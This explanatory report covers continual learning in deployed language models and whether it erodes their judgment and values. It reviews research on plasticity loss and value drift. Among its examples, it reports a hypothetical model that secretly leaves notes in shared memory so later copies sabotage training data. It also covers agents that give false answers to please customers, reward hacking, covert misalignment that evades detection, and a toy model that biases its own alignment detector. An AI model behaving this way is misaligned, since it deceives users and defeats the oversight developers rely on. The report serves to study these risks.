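# Does continual learning erode the judgment and values of deployed AI models?

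## How a deployed model can keep learning, and what might go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Most of its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally stop adjusting the weights before releasing the model. Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment, either because the weights keep changing or because the system saves notes and reads them later. Employees are more useful after a year in a job than on their first day, but a model with fixed weights and no notes starts every job as if it were its first. Over that year, though, some employees also get set in their ways, and a few begin to cut corners in ways they would once have refused to.

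### From training to deployment

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the network processes a huge amount of text, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In fine-tuning, developers train it on instructions paired with good answers. In alignment, they collect human preferences between answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Much of what a model refuses, and how it treats people, comes from this stage. The company then saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment), tests it and releases it.

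After that, nothing a user does changes the weights. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job, for example, has no effect on them, as the Transformer magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* points out. The article considers this a good thing for now, because if every reaction changed the model, malicious users could teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would eventually erode its original training. Fixed weights also mean that people use the same model that testers examined. This is no longer true with continual learning, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might then become invalid.

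Developers replace their deployed models, and they can make a successor by training an existing checkpoint further on a mix of new text and some of the old. The difference between a frozen model and a learning one is therefore partly how often the developer replaces it. A model replaced once a year and a model replaced several times a day are both a series of frozen checkpoints. They differ in how much testing the developer can do between checkpoints, and in whether the model learns from its users' reactions.

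### The routes

Frequent retraining on user feedback shortens the ordinary cycle. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, did this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes adjusting all the model's weights in response to users' reactions and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

It costs less to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, usually with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Transformer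 compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes. Training an adapter once is ordinary customisation, but it becomes continual learning when a company retrains the adapter on each new batch of work.

Some research designs go further and change weights while the model is running. Google's Titans, which appeared at the end of 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The system computes a "key" k and a "value" v from each piece of incoming text, and the memory network M predicts the value from the key. Its error is ‖M(k) − v‖², the squared distance between its prediction and the actual value. A large error marks the input as surprising, and the system then adjusts the memory network's weights slightly to reduce the error, which stores the association.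 A decay term lets old associations fade.

Hope, a later design by the same researchers, extends the idea to almost the whole network, with some blocks of weights updating often and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that reviews both designs, describes a test in which a model had to learn two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model using only the text in its prompt could no longer handle the first language well after it was given the second. With three levels of memory updating at different speeds, the model scored nearly as well as it had on a single language. However, the essay puts the largest Titans model at only 760 million weights and the largest version of Hope trained from scratch at 1.3 billion, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told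 Transformer that the approach probably makes a model "forget a little bit less" and solves nothing fundamental. Cost is another obstacle, because companies serve many customers cheaply by running their requests together through one shared set of weights, which they can't do if each user has a separate set.

The remaining route is external memory, where the weights stay fixed and the system keeps notes. ChatGPT and Claude can summarise past conversations into a profile that the model reads at the start of the next one. Coding agents, models that carry out programming work over many steps, load a file of project instructions at the start of each session and can open folders of saved skills when a task requires them. When a job involves more text than the model can take in at once, the software condenses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the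 agent continues from that.

People disagree about whether a model that saves notes is learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes in weights, and compares a chatbot with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the difference matters because a model that reads notes probably recombines ideas it already has, while changing its weights could build new ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners without changes to their weights. The dispute matters less for judgment and values, because a saved note that a project's tests are a waste of time will change what an agent does the next day, whether or not that is called learning. This report therefore counts external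 memory as continual learning.

### A model that edited its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported another possible route in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and asked it to improve itself. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could write code to read and overwrite its weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked the usual training tools, so every new weight value came from code the model had written.

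The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one type of parameter in every layer that had it. Much of the gain seems to come from the model finishing its answers. The unedited model often reached a result and then failed to stop; on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Fewer answers ended this way after the edit.

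The result came from eight sessions in which the software checked each proposed edit once on reserved practice problems. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew edits that had reduced its score to zero in its own tests, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

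The experiment provides limited evidence about continual learning over months, for two reasons. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits never accumulated. The check before submission consisted only of mathematics problems, so an edit that also changed what the model refuses could have passed. The experiment does show that a model can improve itself by changing its own weights with very little equipment. Fan and colleagues ran each of the sessions that produced the largest gains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. People could therefore set up continual learning for models with public weights without waiting for a large laboratory to offer it.

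### What was in use in late 2026

By then, external memory was a standard feature of the main chatbots and coding agents. Adapters were an ordinary commercial product; Google's Vertex AI platform, for instance, lets customers train them for Gemini models. Weight updates during a conversation remained a research topic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stated flatly that no frontier model could learn from use by updating its weights, and in November 2026 Fan and colleagues still described language models as normally being trained, frozen and then deployed.

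Frequent retraining is harder to assess because the company with the best-documented loop changed hands. SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The two companies had already trained a model together, as Moon (2026) reported in July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. At the end of November, Cursor's product became Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that it kept the agent harness that had made it popular, but a harness is the software around a model, so keeping it doesn't show whether the model learns from users. A leading laboratory therefore owns a product that has learned from live use, but it is uncertain whether the loop still runs or has spread to the Grok models.

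Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), a product write-up, relays xAI's announcement of a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates Grok every week from real-world use. Weekly improvements could come from new weights, new instructions, or better software around the model, and the claim as reported does not distinguish between these. It is therefore weak evidence that xAI updates Grok's weights based on user interactions.

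Laboratories disagreed about how soon this would change. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily by the end of 2026. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the company in January 2026 wanting to pursue continual learning. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a news report, attributes his departure to a dispute with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing architecture was more promising.

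### Plasticity, forgetting, judgment and values

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new. Similarly, a driver who moves from France to Britain and feels at home on the left side of the road within two weeks has more plasticity than one who still drifts to the right after a year. Researchers can measure a network's plasticity by training it on a new task and comparing its progress with that of a newly initialised network.

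Forgetting is the loss of earlier learning. Someone who learned French at school may find, after ten years in Madrid, that only Spanish words come to mind. In neural networks the loss can be abrupt. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when the model trains on new ones. Forgetting also causes practical problems outside language models. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. A model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production, and there was too much sensor data to keep in full and retrain on every time. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, so forgetting is at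 least partly manageable in a narrow setting like this one.

Judgment means choosing the method that suits a case and noticing when a case is unlike the earlier ones. After seeing forty people with flu in a week, a family doctor with good judgment stops to reconsider when the forty-first has a stiff neck, which doesn't fit flu. A colleague who writes "flu" again may know just as much medicine but suffers from entrenchment, which means relying on familiar ways of seeing a problem where they no longer fit.

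A model's values are its stable dispositions about what to pursue, what to refuse and whose interests to respect, as shown in its behaviour. Using the word this way doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. A shop assistant who refuses to sell vodka to a fourteen-year-old, even with the manager away and a sales bonus on offer, has values in this sense. If the assistant makes an exception for a regular customer's son and a year later has stopped checking anyone's age, that is value drift, a gradual change that nobody chose. Developers also revise a model's preferences and safety rules on purpose, which Chen and colleagues call continual alignment. A successful revision of this kind is not drift, just as it isn't drift when a shop openly changes its rules.

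### The stability–plasticity dilemma

Any learner that has to keep old knowledge while taking in new faces a trade-off, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learner that changes too little becomes rigid, and one that changes too much loses what it had. A network with a single weight w is enough to show it. Suppose the old task needs w = 0 and the new task needs w = 1, and the error on each is the squared distance from the right value. To protect the old task, the designer adds a penalty of strength λ for moving away from 0, so that training minimises

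(w − 1)² + λw².

The best value is w = 1/(1 + λ), so no setting of λ makes both errors zero. With no penalty (λ = 0), w moves to 1, and the network learns the new task perfectly but loses the old one. With λ = 1, w is 0.5 and the network is mediocre at both. With λ = 9, w reaches only 0.1, so the network keeps nearly all of its performance on the old task but barely learns the new one.

Real networks have billions of weights, and two tasks rarely conflict in all of them, so designers have some room to reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues group the methods by how they use that room. Rehearsal mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training. It addresses forgetting most directly, but it requires storing the old data, which privacy rules may forbid. Penalties like the one above need no stored data and protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Methods that add modules,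 such as adapters, freeze the old weights and put new learning in the modules. They can bring forgetting close to zero, but old and new skills then help each other less.

### Why rigidity and value drift need separate evidence

Rigidity and value drift need separate measurements. Rigidity is at the end of the λ dial where too little changes, but value drift isn't simply the other end, because the dial sets how much a model changes and values depend on what changes. A model could learn three new programming languages, changing a great many weights, and still refuse exactly the requests it refused before. Small changes can also have visible effects. In an earlier session of the self-editing experiment, Fan and colleagues found that an edit measurably improved accuracy while altering two of the model's matrices by 0.6% and 0.1% of their size.

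The two failures can also occur separately, so each needs its own test. A network that has lost its plasticity may be useless for new work and still decline every harmful request it declined at release. Another may learn as quickly as ever but refuse harmful requests half as often. Researchers can check for lost plasticity by training the network on something new. They can check for drift by giving the same requests to the network and to the tested checkpoint, then comparing, for example, their refusal rates (the share of harmful test requests that each declines).

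Value drift can be a kind of forgetting, because a model's refusals came largely from training and later training can overwrite them like anything else it learned. But a model's values may also drift while its earlier knowledge stays intact, for example if the reward for new work favours pleasing customers over telling them the truth. Remedies for one problem can also worsen another. A strong penalty that holds values near their tested state also slows new learning, and randomising part of a network to restore its ability to learn could erase safety training stored there.

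When a deployed model learns only through external memory, its weights stay fixed, so the network cannot lose plasticity, however long the system runs. An agent built on it can still become rigid, by retrieving last month's solution for a problem that only looks the same, and its conduct can shift as its notes accumulate. Experiments on networks that have lost plasticity therefore provide little evidence about such an agent, even though external memory was the form of continual learning most people were using in 2026.

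## Arguments for and against expecting values to drift

Companies had barely begun to let language models learn on the job by late 2026, so the case for expecting value drift rests largely on argument. Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms. Models may learn from live work instead of data that developers chose carefully, agents may revise their goals by thinking about them, and copies of a model may pass values to one another through shared memory. Each mechanism depends on several premises, some much less certain than others.

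### Training data the developer no longer selects

Before release, a developer decides what a model trains on. It can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of honest behaviour when other training might make the model less honest. After release, a continually learning model trains on whatever work its customers bring and is rewarded for whatever counts as success in that work. If a company rewards a support agent for closing tickets, the agent will probably get better at solving problems, but it may also learn that a confident wrong answer closes a ticket just as well as a correct one.

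Learning from rewards on the job would change a model's values only if some jobs reward conduct that the developer would have trained away. This is plausible, because many human jobs reward such conduct in people. It is less clear how far a model would apply what it learned to other work. An agent could learn to bluff about printer faults but stay honest about medicines, which would limit the damage to one job. Researchers can't yet predict this well, because models sometimes generalise from their training in ways nobody expected.

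The argument also depends on the developer losing control of the data, which is a matter of degree. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor did, still collects each batch of user reactions and can filter the batch or add its own examples before training. The premise holds best for systems whose weights change during use, because no one sees the data before the model learns from it.

### Reflection that rewrites goals

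An agent that works on a project for months has to ask whether particular subgoals are worth pursuing, and it might start asking the same about the goals its developer gave it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls one possible result value systematization, in which the agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people do this when they begin with ordinary moral rules about lying, promises and harm and become utilitarians, who judge every act by its effect on total welfare. A customer support agent might conclude that honesty, patience and brevity had all been ways of satisfying customers. It would then behave much as before, except that it might give a false answer when a customer preferred one.

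The conclusion has to outlast the session in which the agent reached it, and external memory makes this possible. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that accumulated context shifts the beliefs models express, and that memory features amplify the shift. This supports the premise that earlier sessions affect later ones, though a change in expressed beliefs is not necessarily a change in what an agent pursues.

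The weakest premise in the argument from systematization is that an agent will replace its particular values with a simpler one. The agent would have to prefer simplicity strongly enough to override those values, and it isn't obvious why training would produce such a preference. Defenders of the idea point out that two rules can conflict without settling what to do, so an agent that has to act needs a more general principle. But it could instead make an exception for that case, as most people do. Systematization can also improve values. For example, someone who cares about the suffering of neighbours may conclude that the suffering of strangers matters too. Reflection is therefore a much weaker reason to expect values to deteriorate than to expect some change in them.

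### Values that spread through shared memory

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies would be more useful if they could read one another's notes. Mallen (2025), in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, argued that this sharing could let a value held by a few copies become common. In his example, a model sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that humans can't read, to make later copies care more. The concern might grow strong enough to make copies secretly sabotage the developer's future training data.

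A model that values a particular long-term future has a reason to spread that value, because later copies that share it will help bring that future about. Most values give a model no such reason, so values about the long-term future would spread more than others. Mallen considers many of them dangerous. Tests before release could miss the problem because hardly any copies would have these values yet.

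He also called the risk speculative, because nobody had seen a clear example and it was uncertain what form shared memory would take. A commenter was also doubtful, arguing that reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model's weights to reward good results, selects among behaviours much more strongly than a memory bank selects among notes. If such training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, the weaker selection after release probably won't either. The faults most likely to spread would be ones developers already know, such as careless work and reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

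The reply was that a deployed model has a motive to influence its later versions because they can continue its work or undo it, whereas nothing a model makes in a training exercise outlasts the exercise. The commenter's objection seems stronger for written notes than for weight updates that many copies share.

Experiments support the narrower premise that drift can pass from one agent to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models trading in a simulated stock market largely kept to their assigned goal under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to return to it.

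Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents opposing positions on a contested policy. In the five models they tested without discussion, every agent kept its position for 20 rounds. When the agents discussed the policy, they stayed divided with GPT-4.1 and partly with Claude Sonnet 5, but not with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. However, the researchers had assigned these positions, and giving one up after a discussion may be a sign of open-mindedness.

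Low drift in individual agents can also be misleading. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies of characters with different values. By the stricter of its two measures, only 1.9% of characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model, did. Yet the spread of values across the population did not match the intended one. The measure compares a character's later position with its first two conversations, so it misses any distortion present from the start.

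### Whether random change is enough

A more general argument for drift does not depend on bad incentives. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned system, one that behaves as its developers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. Under this hypothesis, drift occurs even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour, provided that their tests are fixed and imperfect. They compare alignment to the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in one place is a specific arrangement that random motion tends to disperse, so keeping the pot warm takes continual effort.

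Clymer and colleagues then identified a flaw in the argument. Developers would notice and correct obvious misbehaviour, so a model would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a specific arrangement. Random change would favour this only if there were far more ways for a model to be covertly misaligned than aligned, if training had a path from alignment to covert misalignment with no loss of performance along the way, and if long training ended up wherever the possibilities are most numerous. They knew of no tests of these claims, and guessed that the hypothesis would turn out either false or harmless. They noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received no training in honesty or harmlessness, reasons in a mostly benign way.

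In their own small experiment, they trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instruction-following examples and checked whether it became more willing to break the law to gain power or preserve itself. It hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini got worse and then improved, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Some misaligned agents were detectable, and the simulation replaced those with aligned agents whose traits were copied from the current population. Agents prone to drift disappeared early, so the rest drifted more and more slowly, and each doubling of the number of steps reduced alignment by roughly the same amount. When few agents were stable at the start, though, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

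A reader who replied to Clymer and colleagues doubted that random damage would produce bad goals, because damage to a model's fine-tuning should push it back towards its pre-trained state, where its bad behaviour would be incoherent. This is reassuring about hidden plots but less so about values in the everyday sense. A model that has lost some of its refusals may still give dangerous instructions to someone with a harmful goal, even if it has no goal of its own.

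A change in values caused by a bad objective counts as value drift. If a developer rewards a model only for completing tasks and the model comes to care about little else, the developer chose the reward, but nobody chose the change in values. The same reader objected to the word "drift" here because the developer has simply trained for the wrong thing. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. Smaller or rarer updates would limit random damage, but a bad objective keeps doing harm until someone replaces it.

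### Why values might hold, or change for the better

Developers train models towards a consistent character, and a deeply instilled character may survive much later training, especially if the developer repeats some of the character training between updates. Clymer and colleagues point to people who have kept roughly the same values for a decade, and to religions and ideologies that have survived although their followers had weaker means of preserving them than AI developers have for preserving a model's values. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because human brains are not adjusted every few hours to raise a score, as a continually trained model might be.

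Some change is also desirable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users whose values shift over time and an AI system that keeps updating its estimate of those values. The estimate smooths out the changes and lags behind them, and users who are insensitive to the mismatch keep using the system heavily while the error grows. A system that never updated its estimate would fall further behind.

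*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a memo from January 2024, considers a similar problem for a civilisation with an aligned superintelligence. If people stop reflecting on their values, they may lock in a future they would have rejected on further thought. If they keep reflecting, they may adopt a bad value system that spreads like a virus. The memo recommends an aversion to any value system that forbids further listening. By that standard, a change in a model's values is easier to accept if it leaves the model open to correction.

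Stability is more desirable in a model that starts with good values. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that resistance to drift can also be dangerous, because a deceptive agent does less harm if it can't stick to a plan for long.

### A simple model of drift

A small calculation helps to show where these arguments disagree. Let x be how far a model's values have moved from their tested state in an unwanted direction, with the scale set so that the developer would refuse to release a model at x = 1. Each update changes x as follows:

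x(t+1) = (1 − λ)x(t) + b + noise

Here b is the bias in the feedback, meaning the average push from each update. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. λ is the pull of an anchor, which is anything that draws a learning model back towards its tested state, such as a penalty for moving away. The values b = 0.001, σ = 0.01 and one update every five hours, or 1,752 a year, are invented for illustration.

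Without an anchor (λ = 0), the pushes add up, and the average shift after a year is 1,752 × 0.001 = 1.75. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, reaching 0.01 × √1,752 = 0.42. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 96% of such models would shift by more than 1 over the year. With no bias, only about 2% would shift that far in either direction.

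In a single update the noise is ten times as large as the bias, so an engineer comparing consecutive checkpoints would see almost nothing but noise. After t updates, the bias adds up to bt and the noise to about σ√t. The two are equal after (σ/b)² = 100 updates, or three weeks, and after that the bias is larger.

With an anchor of λ = 0.01, the average shift levels off at x = b/λ = 0.1, where the pull back equals the push. The standard deviation settles at σ/√(1 − (1 − λ)²), or 0.07. Even this weak anchor greatly limits drift, but it doesn't bring the average shift to zero.

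People who think further training causes only random damage expect b to be near zero. Those who worry that customers will reward bad habits expect b to be positive, and those who trust a well-instilled character expect λ to be large enough.

### Published models of the same kind

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) finds a similar balance for a population of agents with different goals. Oversight pulls each agent towards the intended goal with strength γ, while agents whose goals are rewarded more gain resources. The average goal settles at a distance of Vg/γ from the intended one, where V is the variance of the agents' goals and g is how strongly the environment rewards departures from the intended goal. Stronger oversight reduces this distance but doesn't eliminate it, whereas changing the incentives so that g = 0 eliminates it even when oversight is weak.

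*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) tracks alignment as a share τ between 0 and 1:

dτ/dt = T − τ(T + ηm)

Alignment settles at T/(T + ηm), where T is the effort put into verification and ηm is the pressure towards drift, which comes from what the work calls a measurability gap. If effort and pressure are equal, alignment settles at one half. With no verification, it decays exponentially towards zero. Both works derive these results from assumptions and don't measure how fast a real model would drift.

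*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to external memory. In its example, a user likes mildly spicy food. As the agent repeatedly summarises its own notes, it records that the user likes spicy food, then that the user loves very spicy food, and it finally recommends wings made with one of the hottest peppers. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the error after T rewrites is at most Tε. Correcting the notes against an untouched log every N rewrites keeps the error to at most about Nε, however long the agent runs.

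The first limit assumes the worst case, in which every error points the same way. If errors were random and independent, their total would grow with the square root of T. The second limit assumes that the correction works. Lam and colleagues also measure error on a scale that can't exceed 2, so it couldn't keep growing linearly. Their result is about the accuracy of notes and doesn't establish whether an agent's values change with them.

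Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation of this form to data. They measured how far a model's word probabilities diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, during short conversations. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage in a formal style for eight turns while the instructions pushed it to be chattier. Divergence levelled off. Reminders of the original task lowered the estimated resting level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

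The fitted λ, which measures the pull towards the resting level, was 0.96 for GPT-4.1 and 1.05 for the 70B model without reminders. At λ = 1, the next turn's divergence doesn't depend on the current turn's. The same result would appear if divergence fluctuated around a constant level without accumulating or being pulled back. The models' weights were also fixed, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of months of updates.

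### Sudden tipping

The simple equation compresses all of a model's values into one number, although a model could become more honest and less careful at the same time. It also keeps the bias constant, but a model that has begun to flatter may lose the users who dislike flattery and learn from those who remain. Suppose the bias is instead b + cx, where x is the shift so far, so that it grows as the model drifts. If c is smaller than λ, the shift still settles, at b/(λ − c). With λ = 0.01 and c = 0.005, that is 0.2 instead of 0.1. If c is larger than λ, the shift never settles. At c = 0.02 it grows by about 1% with every update, on top of the original bias b, and doubles roughly every 70 updates once it is large. A modest change in how users respond can therefore make a stable system unstable.

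Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment tipping" for a process in which an agent departs from its constraints, earns a high reward, and therefore departs from them more often. Other agents may also copy what worked. They are concerned with agents that keep adapting after release, a setting in which researchers have measured declines in safety.

The anchor may weaken too. Clymer and colleagues trained a toy model with four adjustable numbers, including its alignment and the bias of the detector that measured alignment. Each time the detector reported a problem, training improved the model's alignment a little and made the detector a little less reliable. Over many steps, the readings stayed good while alignment fell. When the researchers added a penalty for biasing the detector, to represent the performance a real model might lose by evading one, alignment no longer dropped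 to zero.

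## Experiments on networks that lose the ability to learn

Discussion of value drift in deployed models still rests mostly on argument, but researchers can produce loss of plasticity fairly reliably in the laboratory. After a network has been trained on enough tasks in a row with ordinary methods, it often learns new ones worse than a newly initialised network does.

These experiments measure learning speed and accuracy, not judgment or values. Most of the networks classify pictures or play games, so they have no refusal behavior that could erode.

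### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Psychologists noticed the problem in small networks around 2000, but it became widely known through a 2024 paper in Nature, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. In that paper, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair. A thousand categories give about half a million pairs, so the series could run almost indefinitely.

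For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures and then classified 200 pictures it had not seen. When the task changed, the researchers set the weights leading into the two output units to zero and kept all the other weights from the previous task.

The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were on average no harder than earlier ones. The network's early scores therefore show roughly what a fresh network can do, and any long decline means it has become worse at learning. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), reports 89% accuracy on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would give 50%. A linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels, also scores about 77%, so after 2,000 tasks the deep network had almost no advantage left over it.

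When each training step changed the weights only a little, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, presumably because features learned for one pair helped with the next. Larger steps gave the best results on the first two tasks but some of the worst on later ones. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with different sequences of pairs, and one researcher independently reproduced the result in case the original program had a bug.

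A network that keeps its ability to learn can learn faster with experience, a benefit that final accuracy doesn't measure. Dohare and colleagues also tried continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps re-randomising a few little-used units. On the 5,000th task, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the pictures, while a fresh network needed about 125.

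### A growing set of categories

The same researchers compared an experienced network with fresh ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. An 18-layer network began with five categories and received five more at each stage. At every stage it trained for 200 passes on all the categories it had received so far, so forgetting could not explain a poor result.

Even a network with full plasticity would score lower as the number of categories grew from five to 100, because more categories are harder to tell apart. So at each stage, Dohare and colleagues trained a second network from scratch on the same categories. The continually trained network did better than the new one up to 40 categories. After that it did worse, and with all 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. The researchers compare this gap to the accuracy lost by removing batch normalisation, a standard technique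 that keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale.

That loss is much milder than on ImageNet, and it came late. An experimenter who had stopped at 40 categories would have concluded that experience only helps. Dohare and colleagues likewise expect little loss in ordinary practice, where a company trains a network on a large dataset and then fine-tunes it once or twice, because the effect builds up over many tasks.

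### A simulated ant

The case for continual learning is stronger in reinforcement learning, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes the data it learns from. Dohare and colleagues trained an ant-like robot with eight joints to walk forwards in a simulator. They used PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to align language models with human feedback. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, choosing from a range whose highest value was 100 times its lowest. A gait that works on a rough floor fails on a slippery one, so the ant had to learn to walk again.

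The baseline is the ant's own performance during its first 2 million steps, when its network was new. On average over 100 runs, it walked well during that time and then did worse and worse after each change. The decline was partly caused by the default settings of Adam, the algorithm that turned errors into weight changes, because they occasionally allow a very large update. With better settings the ant did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes.

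More surprisingly, the ant also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, so they would rarely see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues point out that the collapse combines forgetting with loss of plasticity, because the ant lost a good way of walking and then could not find one again.

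### Returning to the same Atari games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated those two problems more clearly by sending an agent back to games it had played before. The agent, Rainbow, was among the best of its kind at Atari video games when it learned each game separately. They trained it on a sequence of five or ten games, with 20 million frames per game, then repeated the sequence, keeping its weights throughout. Some experiments ran for 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

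An agent that had only forgotten a game would relearn it as quickly as it first learned it. For their baseline, Abbas and colleagues measured a new agent's performance on its first visit to each game and assumed that an agent reset before every visit would repeat that performance. Rainbow did worse than this baseline, even though a reset agent remembers nothing from earlier visits. Each time Rainbow returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, until it barely improved at all.

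The network's weights changed much less on later visits to a game. In Alien, they changed 20% as much during the tenth visit as during the first. For an agent that played only Alien for as many frames, the figure was 75%. The cycling agent still made large errors, so it had plenty left to learn. If a language model ever reached this state, further training to correct its behaviour would probably work badly too, since correction is also a kind of learning.

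The loss depended on how different the tasks were. When the researchers switched between versions of a single game, Rainbow lost plasticity in Breakout, where some versions let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway it relearned faster each time it returned to a version and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it held steady in all versions but one. Each curve averages only five runs because the experiments took so long. Abbas and colleagues say the results show that such agents can fail, not that they always will.

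### Units that stop responding and weights that grow

Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. The learning algorithm was the same on the first and last tasks and only the weights differed, so random starting weights must have some useful property that training destroys. To identify this property, they trained networks on 800 versions of a handwriting task, each with its own way of scrambling the images' pixels, and tracked three changes in the networks.

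One change is that some units stop responding to their input. Many networks use units that output max(0, wx + b), where x is the input and w and b are adjustable. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and training has pushed w to 2 and b to −3. Then wx + b is never higher than −1, so the unit always outputs zero. Training adjusts w and b according to how a small change in each would affect the error. Here a small change in either would leave the output at zero, so this rule leaves both unchanged. Researchers call such a unit dead. At one setting, up to a quarter of the units died over the 800 tasks. In Abbas and colleagues' cycling agent, fewer than 1% of the units in the later layers still produced nonzero outputs.

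The weights also grew steadily larger. Large weights tend to make the error rise steeply when the weights change in some directions and hardly at all in others. Each training step must then be short enough not to overshoot in the steep directions, which makes progress in the flat ones very slow.

### Shrinking diversity

A layer with 1,000 units is of little use for learning something new if all the units respond to nearly the same thing. Researchers measure this with the effective rank. They record the output of every unit in a layer for many examples and arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each unit. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of this matrix measure how strongly the outputs vary along each independent pattern. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and

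effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If a layer has four units and four equal singular values, each value's share of the total is 0.25 and the effective rank is exactly 4. If the singular values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer has little more than one working feature. Ordinary rank would be 4 in both cases because it counts every nonzero singular value, however small.

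In the handwriting experiment, the effective rank fell as the network lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues suggest that training tends to find a solution that uses few features. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but the network then starts the next task with a poorer set of features, and the problem worsens with each task.

Changes in dead units, weight size and effective rank do not fully explain why networks lose the ability to learn. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of this ability worse, although all three measures looked much the same as without it.

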